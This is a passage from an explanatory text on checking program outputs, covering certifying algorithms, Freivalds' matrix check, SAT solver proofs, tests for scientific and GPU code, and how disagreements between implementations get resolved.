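This check rules out every shorter route by looking at each road once in each direction. A good route-finding program is nearly as fast, so the checker's main advantage here is that it is much simpler.

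To make the last condition easy to check, the program can also output the final road of its route to each town. For D, at distance 5, it outputs C–D, and the tester confirms that 5 is the distance to C plus the length of the road (4 + 1). McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, prove that this check is enough if every road has a positive length. It can fail if some roads have length 0. Suppose A–B has length 1 and B–C has length 0, and the program reports 0 for all three towns. If it gives C–B as the final road to B and B–C as the final road to C, both distances pass the check, although neither route leads back to A. Numbering the towns and requiring each zero-length final road to come from a lower-numbered town prevents this.

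### Checking a matrix product

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a product of two matrices can take much less work than computing it. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. To check whether AB = C, the tester picks a vector r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that this needs only three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² steps. For n = 1,000, that is three million steps instead of a billion.

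Suppose a program multiplies A = [[1,2],[3,4]] by B = [[5,6],[7,8]] and returns C = [[19,22],[43,51]], where the last number should be 50. If r is (0,1), then Br is (6,8) and A(Br) is (22,50), but Cr is (22,51), so the product is wrong. If r is (1,0), both sides are (19,43) and the check misses the error, because the zero removes the second column from the comparison. The vector (1,1) also exposes the error and (0,0) doesn't, so an r chosen at random from these four vectors has a one-half chance of missing it.

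Any wrong product passes a single trial with probability at most 1/2. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and fix every number in r except the jth. In the row with the wrong entry, switching the jth number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of the error, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Twenty independent trials all miss the error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact, but with floating-point numbers the tester has to allow for rounding.

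Freivalds' guarantee covers every wrong product, unlike a score from mutation testing. The probability of catching an error comes from the tester's random choice of r, so it doesn't depend on which mistakes programmers tend to make.

The check is useful when someone else does the computing. *Maverick* (2026) uses a version of it to verify language-model computations on another party's computer. This version chooses the entries of r from a large finite set of numbers, which reduces the chance of missing an error in one trial to at most one divided by the size of the set. But when the task is to multiply one matrix by one vector, the check takes as much work as the multiplication.

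### Program checkers and self-correction

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined this kind of check in general terms in 1989. A program checker for a function f receives a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. The checker must accept if P is right on every input and reject if P(x) is wrong, in each case with a probability as close to 1 as the tester wants. If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. The checker must also be simpler than any known program for f, since otherwise it could be a second implementation with the same faults.

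For example, suppose a program decides whether two road maps are identical apart from the names of the towns, and it returns "different" for maps G and H. The checker can test this answer even though it comes without evidence. It picks G or H at random, copies it, shuffles the names of the towns and runs the program on the copy and G. If the maps do differ, a correct program will return "same" for every copy of G and "different" for every copy of H. If they are identical apart from the names, the copy contains no clue about which map it came from, so the program's answer will fail to match the checker's choice half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of missing the error below one in a million.

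Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further by testing and correcting programs for numerical functions. A self-tester uses the program's own outputs to estimate how often it is wrong. A self-corrector gets the right answer on any input by using a program that is right on most inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how the user can choose the confidence level for both.

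Their basic example is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). For instance, multiplying by 7 and keeping the last two digits is linear if sums also keep only their last two digits. The test picks x and y at random and checks the equation. This is a metamorphic relation with a theorem about how much a pass proves. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove it for functions that turn a string of bits into one bit. If the program passes with probability at least 1 − ε, it differs from some linear function on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) proves a similar result for a variant of the test that covers other kinds of numbers. If the program fails that test with probability μ < 1/10, it differs from some linear function on at most a fraction 2μ of the inputs.

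Suppose the program that multiplies by 7 returns 43 instead of 42 for the input 6. The self-corrector picks a random number, say 50, and subtracts the program's answer for 50 from its answer for 56, which gives 92 − 50 = 42. Taken separately, 50 and 56 are each random inputs, so if the program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the result is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. When ε is 1%, a majority vote among five such attempts is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Voting works here because each attempt uses a new random number, whereas programs from different authors can all fail on the same hard input.

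The test doesn't identify which linear function the program computes. A program that should multiply by 7 but multiplies by 8 passes every time, so the tester must also confirm a known value, such as 7 for the input 1. Self-correction also requires a way to derive the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. This is often possible in arithmetic, but the distance from town A to town D doesn't follow from the distances between random pairs of towns.

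### Answers that come with a witness

Blum and Kannan mainly wanted to check programs without changing them. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher decided to change the programs instead, after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One LEDA program tested whether a network of points and lines could be drawn flat without any lines crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent them a network that had failed this test, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Finding the bug took them some days.

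McConnell and colleagues concluded that a program should prove its answers in a way the user can easily check. They call an algorithm certifying if it returns, with each output, a witness that a checker can use to confirm that the output is right for that input. For example, a program might return 3 as the greatest common divisor of 15 and 21, with the witness 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. Any number that divides both 15 and 21 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 3. Since 3 itself divides both numbers, it is the greatest common divisor.

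For the drawing problem, a layout without crossings is a witness for "yes". A witness for "no" is one of two small patterns inside the network, such as five points that are all connected to each other. To check a "no", the user only has to understand why these patterns can't be drawn without crossings. The user doesn't need the much harder theorem that every network that can't be drawn this way contains one of them. Finding a pattern made the program slower at first, because the time needed grew with the square of the network's size. Mehlhorn and Näher later found a method that was about as fast as the original program.

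A certifying program can be tested on any input, so a generator can supply millions of inputs and the checker can check each output. Passing those tests doesn't guarantee that the next output will be correct. A shortest-path program may compute the right distances from A but the wrong ones from B. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* therefore distinguishes between proving one output correct and proving the program correct. Users of LEDA can run its checkers after every call, which catches wrong outputs as they occur, even if nobody ever finds the fault that caused them.

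### Proofs from SAT and SMT solvers

Witnesses matter most today in solvers. A SAT solver, a simpler relative of an SMT solver, decides whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Anyone can check a "sat" answer by substituting the values the solver found. An "unsat" answer is harder to check because it covers every possible choice, so modern solvers can log their deductions as a proof.

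Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof has two steps. The first adds the condition "x" and lists conditions 1 and 2 as the reason. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step lists the new condition and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true, and condition 4 then fails. No values satisfy all the conditions, so the answer is "unsat".

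In the older DRAT format, a proof lists the new conditions without the reasons for them, so the checker has to search for the reasons. The LRAT format includes the reasons, so the checker only has to follow the steps. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking LRAT proofs from the solver CaDiCaL now takes less time than solving. The proofs can be huge, though. Philipp tested a checker on proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

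According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* page (2020), the competition first required such proofs in 2013, in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. In 2020 the organisers extended the requirement to everyone in the main track. The 2026 rules, in the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, disqualify any solver that gives a wrong answer or certificate. Mathematicians also use this kind of proof. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), a solver searches exhaustively for certain number grids and logs a proof that it has missed none. Each time it finds a grid, it adds a condition that excludes that grid, and the proof checker accepts these conditions without checking them.

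A reliable checker lets people use a solver they have no reason to trust. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had AI agents write separate SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 each. Nobody had to review the nearly 500,000 lines of code in the selected solvers for correctness, because a checker tested every answer. Even with checking time included, these solvers scored about five times better on average than the best of four earlier competition winners. A solver built from over a hundred prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, although another solver won overall.

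Green and colleagues also ran each solver on families it was not written for. The checkers rejected answers from seven combinations of solver and family, and one rejection exposed a real bug that a human reviewer could easily have overlooked. The solver read its input in 64-kilobyte blocks and lost any minus sign that fell exactly at the end of a block.

Checking can still be slow. On one family of problems, the agents' solver scored 917 times better than the baseline before checking time was counted, but more than three times worse afterwards, because its proofs were quick to write and slow to check. Green and colleagues also found that real systems often run solvers without proof logs and trust the answer.

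Proofs from SMT solvers are less developed. These solvers also reason about numbers and other data, and they rewrite the formula before they start, so a proof has to justify much more. Philipp notes that earlier checkers skip some steps or cover only some of the solvers' rules. SMT-COMP (2026), the solvers' annual competition, lists five tracks, none of them for proofs. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write proofs and build checkers for them. The checkers certified all 3,726 "unsat" answers in his main test, including 16 that needed a separate method. But the agents had designed the proof format for the programs in that test, so the result doesn't show how many answers the format would cover for other programs.

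### Faults in the checker

Six of the seven rejections that Green and colleagues saw were false alarms, which occurred because a tool that prepares proofs for the checker mishandled conditions containing the same variable twice. Philipp also found misses, which are worse here because they let a wrong answer pass as proved. One widely used checker accepted a proof whose last step gave no reasons. Another accepted a false proof because it read −010 as −8, treating the leading zero as a sign of base eight, as some programming languages do.

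A short checker is easier to prove correct than the program it checks. Rizkallah's checker for shortest routes and its machine-checked proof take about 450 lines together. However, a correctness proof may not cover the whole checker. The one for an early version of one of Philipp's checkers left out the code that prints the verdict. When mutation testing swapped the two verdicts, the altered checker still passed formal verification, although it printed "verified" for every input proof it rejected.

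A proof can also be valid for the wrong problem. A new SMT solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, so it could return "unsat" because of a contradiction that was no longer part of the problem. Its proof was correct for the problem as Sundance had read it. The checker therefore has to read the original input. A checker for the route program must use the real map and the right meaning of "shortest".

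### Tasks without a cheap check

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms in 2010, but also of many problems without one. Sometimes only part of the answer is easy to check. If a program looks for the shortest round trip through every town on a map, anyone can confirm the length of its trip by adding up the roads. But there is no known type of witness that is always short and proves that no other trip is shorter. SAT solvers have a similar problem, because for some formulas the shortest proof that the usual method can produce grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

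Other tasks have no exact statement that a witness could prove. A program that summarises a report should keep the important points, but a checker cannot confirm that the summary keeps them without a definition of "important".

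## How is scientific software tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Programs that calculate the temperature inside a reactor or the climate in 2080 rarely output evidence that makes their answers easy to check, and even a correct program usually returns an approximation. A tester can't reject an output just because it differs from the true value, so they have to judge whether the difference is larger than it should be.

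### Four sources of error

Weyuker listed three sources of error in numerical software: the mathematical model, the program and the computer's rounding. Suppose a program calculates the temperature along a heated metal rod. The model may ignore heat that escapes through the sides, and the programmer may have typed a plus sign instead of a minus. The computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so 3 × (1/3) can come out as 0.9999999 (Roy, 2004, *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*).

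A fourth source is discretisation. Temperature varies continuously along the rod, but a computer can calculate it only at a finite number of points. The program therefore replaces the exact equation with an approximate one that links the temperatures at neighbouring points. Moving the points closer together reduces the error but makes the program take longer to run.

An error from one source can hide an error from another. If a calculated temperature is 2% above the measured one, any of the four sources could be responsible, or two larger errors may partly cancel. In *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, Kelly, Gray and Shao (2011) mention researchers who wrongly changed their scientific models to compensate for a coding mistake they had not noticed. Kelly, Gray and Shao recommend looking for coding mistakes first, and in small parts of the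 program, where the other errors hide them less.

### Choosing a tolerance

Because of rounding, two correct programs can return slightly different numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a program that splits a sum among many processors may add them in a different order from one that doesn't. Testers therefore replace "equal" with "within a tolerance". A common rule compares an output c with a reference value r and accepts it if

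|r − c| ≤ a + b|c|

Here a is the absolute tolerance and b is the relative tolerance. If both are 0.01, an output of 1.02 passes when the right answer is 1. An output of 0 also passes when the right answer is 0.005, even though the error is 100%.

Narrowing the tolerance catches more faults but causes more false alarms. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) cites an experiment by Sarkar on GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one calculation on a graphics processor. Fitting the tolerance to each type of calculation raised the share of planted faults caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but it also raised the number of false alarms from none to 20 among 1,882 correct cases. That seems a good trade-off for most purposes. *Mutation Sensitivity Testing* (Hook and Kelly, 2009) found that narrowing the tolerance is often more effective than running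 more tests.

A tester can also derive a tolerance from the arithmetic. For a sum of N numbers, Shah and Shrestha allow an error of about 4ε√N times the scale of the numbers, where ε is the relative precision of the number format. The allowed error grows with the square root of N because rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. For 1,000 numbers with a scale of 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this gives about 0.000015, which is hundreds of times tighter than 0.01. But Wu and Mitchell write in *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms* that people generally test numerical code by hand, with vaguely defined thresholds.

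### Known solutions and identities

One of Weyuker's techniques is to run the program on simple cases with known solutions. But a case is often simple because part of the equation drops out. In Roy's example, a fluid lies between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The fluid's velocity changes linearly across the gap, so its second derivative is zero and the term for internal friction disappears. A program with a mistake in that term could still return the right velocities.

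Weyuker also suggested checking identities, such as sin²x + cos²x = 1. The wrong value 0.68 falls within her bounds for the sine of 42°, but it fails this check if the program's cosine is right, because 0.68² + 0.7431² is about 1.015. A tolerance of 0.02 would be too loose to catch the error. The check is useless if the program calculates the cosine as √(1 − sin²x), because the sum is then 1 whatever the sine is. It also can't detect that a program has treated 42 degrees as 42 radians, because the identity holds for every angle.

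Her other technique is to check the rate of convergence. Theory often predicts how fast the discretisation error should shrink as the points move closer together, so a tester can repeat the calculation with smaller steps and check whether the error shrinks at that rate. This works best when the exact solution is known, which testers can arrange for a very wide range of equations.

### Manufactured solutions

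In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester chooses a solution first and then works out which problem it solves.

For the rod, the equation is −u″ = f, where u is the temperature at position x and f is the heat supplied there, in suitable units. The rod runs from x = 0 to x = 1, and both ends stay at temperature 0. The tester chooses u = sin(πx), which is 0 at both ends. Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so f must be π² sin(πx). The tester gives the program this f and checks whether it returns sin(πx).

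The program divides the rod into steps of length h and approximates the second derivative with central differences:

−(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)/h² = fᵢ

The error of this approximation is proportional to h², so halving the step should divide the error by four. The largest error is about 0.0083 when h is 0.1 and 0.0021 when h is 0.05, a ratio of 4. Roy gives a general formula for the observed order of accuracy:

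p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln(h₂/h₁)

E₁ is the error with the smaller step h₁, and E₂ is the error with the larger step h₂. Here p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, so the program is second-order, as it should be.

The table compares the correct program with three faulty ones.

| Program | Largest error, h = 0.1 | Largest error, h = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0083 | 0.0021 | 4.0 |
| Multiplies u″ by 1.01 | 0.0017 | 0.0079 | 0.2 |
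| Sets u to 0 one step before the end of the rod | 0.31 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Averages f over the two neighbouring points | 0.041 | 0.010 | 4.0 |

With the larger step, the program that multiplies u″ by 1.01 is more accurate than the correct one. Discretisation makes the temperature slightly too high, the mistake makes it too low, and the two errors nearly cancel. A tester who tried only that step would prefer the faulty program. With the smaller step, there is less discretisation error to offset the mistake, so the faulty program's total error grows.

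Setting the wrong point to 0 is an off-by-one mistake that makes the program first-order, so the error only halves when h is halved. Averaging f makes the errors about five times as large as they should be, but the program still passes because the extra error also shrinks with h². Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan note in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification* that this kind of test doesn't identify coding errors of the same order as the numerical method.

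A tester needs the exact solution to catch the factor of 1.01. Without it, the tester could still compare the program's answers for the middle of the rod, which are 0.9983, 0.9921 and 0.9906 for steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The gaps between these answers shrink by a factor of about four, as they should, but the answers are approaching 0.990 instead of the correct value of 1.

The choice of solution matters too. For the rod, a parabola can't be used to measure the rate, because central differences are exact for parabolas and only rounding error would remain. Roy recommends smooth functions whose derivatives don't vanish, with no term of the equation much larger than the others. He also advises keeping rounding error, and the error from stopping a repeated calculation early, at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. Most programs have to be modified to accept the extra source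 terms.

The method works on much harder equations than this one. Roy describes a test of two airflow programs on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, in which both were close to second-order. *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) describes a test with four planted mistakes. With one of them, the program still converged to the right solution, but at first order, which revealed the mistake.

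*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, states that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. But the method gives no evidence about options the test didn't use, and it generally can't detect mistakes that only make a program slow or fragile. In 2004, Roy considered solutions with sudden jumps, such as shock waves, an open research problem. The method also doesn't test the scientific model. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which tests a plasma simulator, calls code verification "a purely mathematical exercise". If the model ignores heat that the real rod loses through its sides, a program that passes every such test will still get the rod's temperature wrong.

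### Nine seismic packages

Kelly and colleagues report that scientists nearly always test whether their science is right, and assume that coding mistakes will be obvious when the whole model runs. But these mistakes can stay hidden for years, even in commercial scientific software. *Software testing in a scientific research group* found that scientists, who rarely have training in software engineering, use intuition to reinvent techniques similar to those software engineers use.

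Oil companies search for oil by recording sound waves reflected by rocks and processing the recordings. Because these companies compete, they had separately written programs for the same published algorithms. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, ran nine such packages, all in the same language, on the same data with the same settings. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports how far the results diverged over 14 processing steps. After the first step, which only converts the data to another format, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%. By the last, where geologists start to interpret the data, the spread was around 100%. Hatton thought that differences this large could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

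Rounding doesn't explain this, because the results of a single package run on different machines had agreed to about four figures. Some packages had shifted the data by one or two time steps, a typical off-by-one mistake, and Hatton removed these shifts before measuring the differences. Several times, the researchers reported a discrepancy to a package's developers. Each report led to the discovery of a fault, and correcting the fault removed the discrepancy.

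This is good evidence that coding faults caused much of the disagreement, though the researchers traced only some of the discrepancies. A tester could not have just picked the best package as a reference, because different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps. Agreement between the packages would not have shown that their results were correct either, because, as Roy warns, new programs often borrow from earlier algorithms.

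Coding agents make such comparisons much easier. Big Muddy Blog (2026) describes how the economist Scott Cunningham used Claude Code to analyze how closing mental hospitals affected homicide, running the same analysis in six statistical packages. For some versions of the analysis, the packages gave very different results from identical data and settings. They handled problems with statistical weights differently, sometimes without any message to the user.

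### A sign error in five papers

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of two proteins, MsbA and EmrE. The group retracted all five in 2006 and 2007. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains what went wrong. The X-ray measurements come in pairs, and the small difference within each pair helps researchers work out the structure. A program written in the group's laboratory swapped the two measurements in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference. The calculation produced a mirror image of the correct map, and the researchers fitted an ordinary protein into it.

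To see why nobody noticed the mistake, Jeffrey reversed the sign in data from two other proteins. The usual quality statistics barely changed, because they depend on the size of the differences, which the reversal did not affect. The mistake is hard to overlook in a sharp map, where the protein's spirals turn the wrong way, but their direction is very difficult to see at the much lower resolution of the first MsbA study.

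The one warning sign was that the model had a suspiciously high error on data held back from the fitting. The researchers blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the error. According to Kelly and colleagues, they were adjusting the model to compensate for a coding mistake.

Other scientists had doubts. The Scientist's *Retracted structures* quotes one who "knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why". Chang told Gawrylewski, a reporter for the magazine, that he had not questioned the program's output at the time. A test with a known answer, such as running the program on sharp data from a protein whose structure was already established, would probably have exposed the mistake.

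### Climate models and ensembles

Climate models are also hard to test because they are chaotic. A change in the last digit of one temperature eventually produces different weather everywhere, so two correct versions of a model can disagree on every day's weather. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) explains that requiring identical output is not useful, because legitimate code changes also alter the output.

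Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, compare distributions instead of single runs. *HECT* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Scientists run a trusted version of the model many times, changing the initial temperatures by around 10⁻¹⁴ each time. The results show how much the model's output varies by chance. This set of runs is called an ensemble.
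2. They run the new version a few times.
3. They average each climate variable over the globe and reduce the averages to 50 scores, each of which combines variables that tend to change together.
4. The new version fails if its scores fall too far outside the range of the trusted runs.

Scientists have used this test to check that the model still behaved properly after a move to a new supercomputer. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to another model.

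A pass means only that the new version is statistically indistinguishable from the trusted one, so any fault in the trusted version becomes part of the standard. The test also helps little when scientists intend to change the results. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) gives the example of adding a new physical process, which should change the output.

### An AI-written climate model

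Translating a model into another programming language suits these methods because the original program can serve as the reference. In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026) used Claude Code to translate the climate model NICAM from Fortran to C++. The agent worked through about 140,000 lines of Fortran and wrote about 35,000 lines of C++, while people reviewed its plans and results.

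For each routine, the researchers recorded inputs and outputs from the Fortran model and ran the new code on the same inputs. The outputs normally had to agree to within a relative error of 10⁻¹³ or an absolute error of 10⁻¹². This tolerance is practical for a single call because rounding errors have had no time to accumulate or be amplified by chaos.

One fault passed all of these tests. The new model was missing code that calculates the surface temperature at the start of a run. The tests of individual routines took that temperature from the Fortran recordings, so they passed without the missing code. Ren and colleagues found the fault by running the whole model for a short period and comparing its energy budget with the original's. The comparison showed that the radiation reaching the surface was consistently wrong.

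After finishing the translation, the researchers ran the Fortran and translated versions 100 times each. For each quantity, they measured how many standard deviations a run of the translation lay from the average of the Fortran runs, and they concluded that the two versions were consistent. Together, the tests are convincing evidence that the translation is faithful, but a faithful translation would also preserve any mistake in the Fortran.

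### GPU kernels

AI systems also write many GPU kernels, and developers usually accept a kernel if its output is close to that of a reference program on a few random inputs. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), the benchmark KernelBench uses five random inputs, all of the same shape. A GPU typically processes an array in blocks. If the blocks hold 128 numbers and every test array has 1,024, every block is full, so the tests don't reveal mistakes in how the kernel handles a partly filled block.

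*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) retested 838 AI-written kernels that earlier projects had accepted. Five random inputs at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ exposed failures in 177 of them. Using 32 random inputs raised this only to 179, whereas 32 tests with boundary values, such as zeros and extremely large numbers, exposed failures in 309. Some failures appear only with certain kinds of input. One program was supposed to return a copy of its input with the negative numbers replaced by zero, but it also overwrote the original data, which no test with only positive inputs could have shown.

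The tolerance had a smaller effect. Among 668 kernels that earlier runs had flagged, tightening it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ raised the number that failed on five random inputs from 109 to 160. A broader suite of up to 32 tests found failures in 661 kernels at either tolerance. The figure of 661 overstates how many kernels compute wrong numbers, because the suite also tested lower-precision number formats, which many kernels could not run and their publishers may never have promised to support. Of the 548 kernels that had passed five random inputs, 136 failed on ordinary 32-bit numbers and another 362 failed only in the lower-precision formats.

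Some of Shah and Shrestha's checks need no tolerance. One puts infinities and "not a number" values (the result of calculations such as 0/0) into the input, and requires the kernel's output to contain such values in exactly the same places as the reference output. Of 2,638 kernels that a public project had accepted, 39.5% failed at least one of the checks without a tolerance. Leaving out the check on special values lowers the figure to 8.7%, so the result depends heavily on whether failing to preserve these values counts as a fault. Shah and Shrestha argue that it does, because each kernel is meant to replace an existing operation exactly. A kernel that turns "not a number" into an ordinary number can also hide the first sign that a calculation has gone wrong.

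Harsher inputs can also raise more false alarms. Li and colleagues tried their methods on ten kernels with planted bugs and 16 that other researchers had labelled correct. Five random inputs caught all ten bugs and flagged none of the 16. The boundary values also caught all ten bugs but flagged seven of the 16. The broader suite also flagged seven, on inputs close to the largest number the format can hold. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the labels or the alarms were wrong, because they had not kept the outputs.

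## When a check fails, how is it decided what is wrong?

If the route program violates the road property on some map, it probably has a fault, but there are other explanations. The map may contain a one-way street, which the tester did not consider when writing the property, or the property may contain a mistake. When the check compares two programs, the second one may be at fault. The specification may also leave a case open. If it does not define what to return when no route connects two towns, one program may return −1 and the other an error message, and neither is wrong.

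Checking these possibilities in order saves work. A computer can do much of the early work of confirming that the input is valid, making it smaller and setting aside repeats of the same failure. Deciding which side is wrong more often requires a person.

### Checking and reducing the input

McKeeman discarded invalid C programs before anyone looked at them. To make the remaining failures easy to repeat, his system wrapped each test in a script that recorded the compiler's version and settings and reran the test.

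The next step is to shorten the input. Delta debugging, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, does this by deleting large pieces first and smaller ones later. Suppose a failing map has eight roads, but only roads 1, 2 and 6 matter, because they form a triangle in which the direct road is longer than the other two together. The tool deletes roads 1–4 and the failure disappears. It restores them and deletes roads 5–8, but the failure disappears again, so it tries pairs. The failure remains after the tool deletes roads 3 and 4, and then 7 and 8. The tool then tries single roads and finds that it can also delete road 5. Deleting any of the last three makes the failure disappear, so it stops. On a map with a million roads, one successful deletion at the start can remove half a million of them.

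The result is a failing input from which the tool can't remove any single piece. A smaller one may still exist, because some pieces have to be removed together. In a C program, deleting an opening brace without its closing brace leaves code that no compiler accepts. McKeeman's reducer could therefore delete a matching pair as one of its 23 kinds of change, and it repeated the whole list until a full round changed nothing. C-Reduce, a later tool from the University of Utah, adds many changes that depend on the structure of C, such as replacing a function call with the function's body. The user supplies a short script that checks whether each smaller version still shows the problem. The script must also reject invalid programs, because otherwise the tool may delete the line that gives a variable its first value and end with a tiny program for which compilers can correctly produce different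 results.

Reduction can also lose a bug. *Finding 1,500 bugs in the SMT Solvers Z3 and CVC5* (Winterer, 2022) shows a formula with no solution for which Z3 and CVC4 both wrongly returned "sat". On the reduced formula, Z3 was still wrong but CVC4 gave the right answer, so the reduced formula alone would not have revealed CVC4's bug.

*Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) describes a later tool that avoids this step by going through formulas from smallest to largest, so the failing formulas it finds are already short.

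### Grouping duplicates

Several of the shortened failures may have the same cause. Paul W. (2024), who worked on compilers at Digital, replied on a mailing list to a former colleague who remembered an early tester filing about 300 reports against the company's C compiler in one night. Many of the reports came from the same few bugs.

Crashes are fairly easy to group, since a tool can compare the places where the program stopped. Wrong answers give no such clue, and McKeeman's team sorted out the duplicates by hand. John Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, doubts that a perfect automatic method is possible, because people decide what counts as one bug. In *Responsible and Effective Bugfinding*, he advises holding back a possible duplicate report until the developers have fixed the similar ones, then rerunning the test, which will still fail if the bug is a different one.

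This works well but slowly, and the number of bugs counted depends on the fixes. Suppose the route program fails both when a road is missing from its table and when a road appears twice. A programmer who rewrites the code that loads the map may fix both failures at once, so they count as one bug, while one who patches only the first case will leave the second to be counted separately.

### Finding the faulty side

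When a solver answers "sat" and supplies values, a tester can check the answer by substituting them into the formula. Other disagreements require someone to read the rules of the formula language. In one of Winterer's examples, the question is whether there is a number *a* for which 2*a*/*a*, *a*/*a* and 1 are all equal. Z3 returned "unsat" and CVC4 returned "sat". CVC4 was right, because SMT-LIB, the standard language for these formulas, lets division by zero have any value. If *a* is 0, both fractions are 0/0, which can be 1. A tester relying on school mathematics would have blamed CVC4, because there 2*a*/*a* is 2 for every *a* except 0, and division by 0 is not allowed.

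Voting is quicker when there are more than two implementations. McKeeman suggested measuring compilers by how often they disagree with the majority, leaving the developers of the outvoted compiler to fix the bug or prove the majority wrong. This doesn't work when the vote is tied. In 2011 Regehr ran a small program from Csmith through six C tools, and they split three against three. GCC, CompCert and a research tool called KCC printed 0, while Clang and the compilers from Microsoft and Intel printed 1.

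The program evaluated `x >= (0, s.f1)`, where `x` was −3 and `s.f1` was a one-bit number equal to 0. The comma means "calculate both and keep the second". C normally converts such a small number to an ordinary signed integer before comparing it, so the comparison is false, which C prints as 0. If the compiler instead treats the small number as a full-sized unsigned one, it has to convert −3 to unsigned as well. Unsigned numbers can't be negative, so −3 wraps around to 4,294,967,293 and the comparison becomes true.

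Regehr thought that either the program was invalid or ambiguous, or three of the six tools were wrong. At first he was fairly sure that 0 was correct. Several readers of his blog wrongly objected that any result was allowed because the program never gave the small number a value; in fact, C sets global variables to zero. John McCall, a compiler developer, raised a better objection. The standard applies the conversion to "a bit-field", which is C's name for a number stored in this way, but is unclear about whether the result of a comma expression still counts as one.

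Adding more compilers to the vote would not have helped. Readers tried about fifteen others, and most printed 1. Cuoq later pointed out that Frama-C, his team's tool, would have broken the tie in favour of 0, which he considers the correct reading. A member of the C standards committee told Regehr's readers that the next edition of the standard would make the answer 0, although another reader doubted that the new wording was enough. Clang's developers had already changed their compiler.

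### When the rules permit both answers

In other cases the standard deliberately leaves the choice to the implementation, as it does for some disagreements between certificate libraries. A certificate authority that a browser trusts usually has its own certificate, which may limit the authority to vouching for certain websites, such as those ending in .fr. RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates, allows software to obey or ignore limits in a trusted authority's own certificate. If the authority vouches for a .com site, one library may reject the site's certificate and another accept it, and both follow the standard.

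A tester can set the comparison to ignore this kind of difference, just as a tester of route programs can treat −1 and "no route" as the same answer. But someone has to decide that the difference is harmless, and users may disagree if a website opens in one browser and not in another. Each exception also hides any real fault that produces the same pattern of answers.

### Why a small counterexample helps

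A reviewer can judge a counterexample by considering one input, whereas approving a program means considering what it does on every possible input. A triangle of roads with lengths 1, 1 and 3 is enough to show that the route program is faulty, and a reviewer can see why with simple addition, without reading any code. This is why Keles could check his 500 or more bug reports by hand, reading a short snippet, the expected behaviour and the actual behaviour for each.

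The maintainers disputed only one report, which is good evidence for the software he tested, but the rules for that software were fairly clear. People disagreed about the comma expression even though the program was about ten lines long and dozens of them could run it within minutes. Its small size made it clear what the compilers did, but not what the standard required. Reduction did make the disagreement precise enough for a committee to settle in a sentence or two, which would have been hopeless with a program of several hundred lines.

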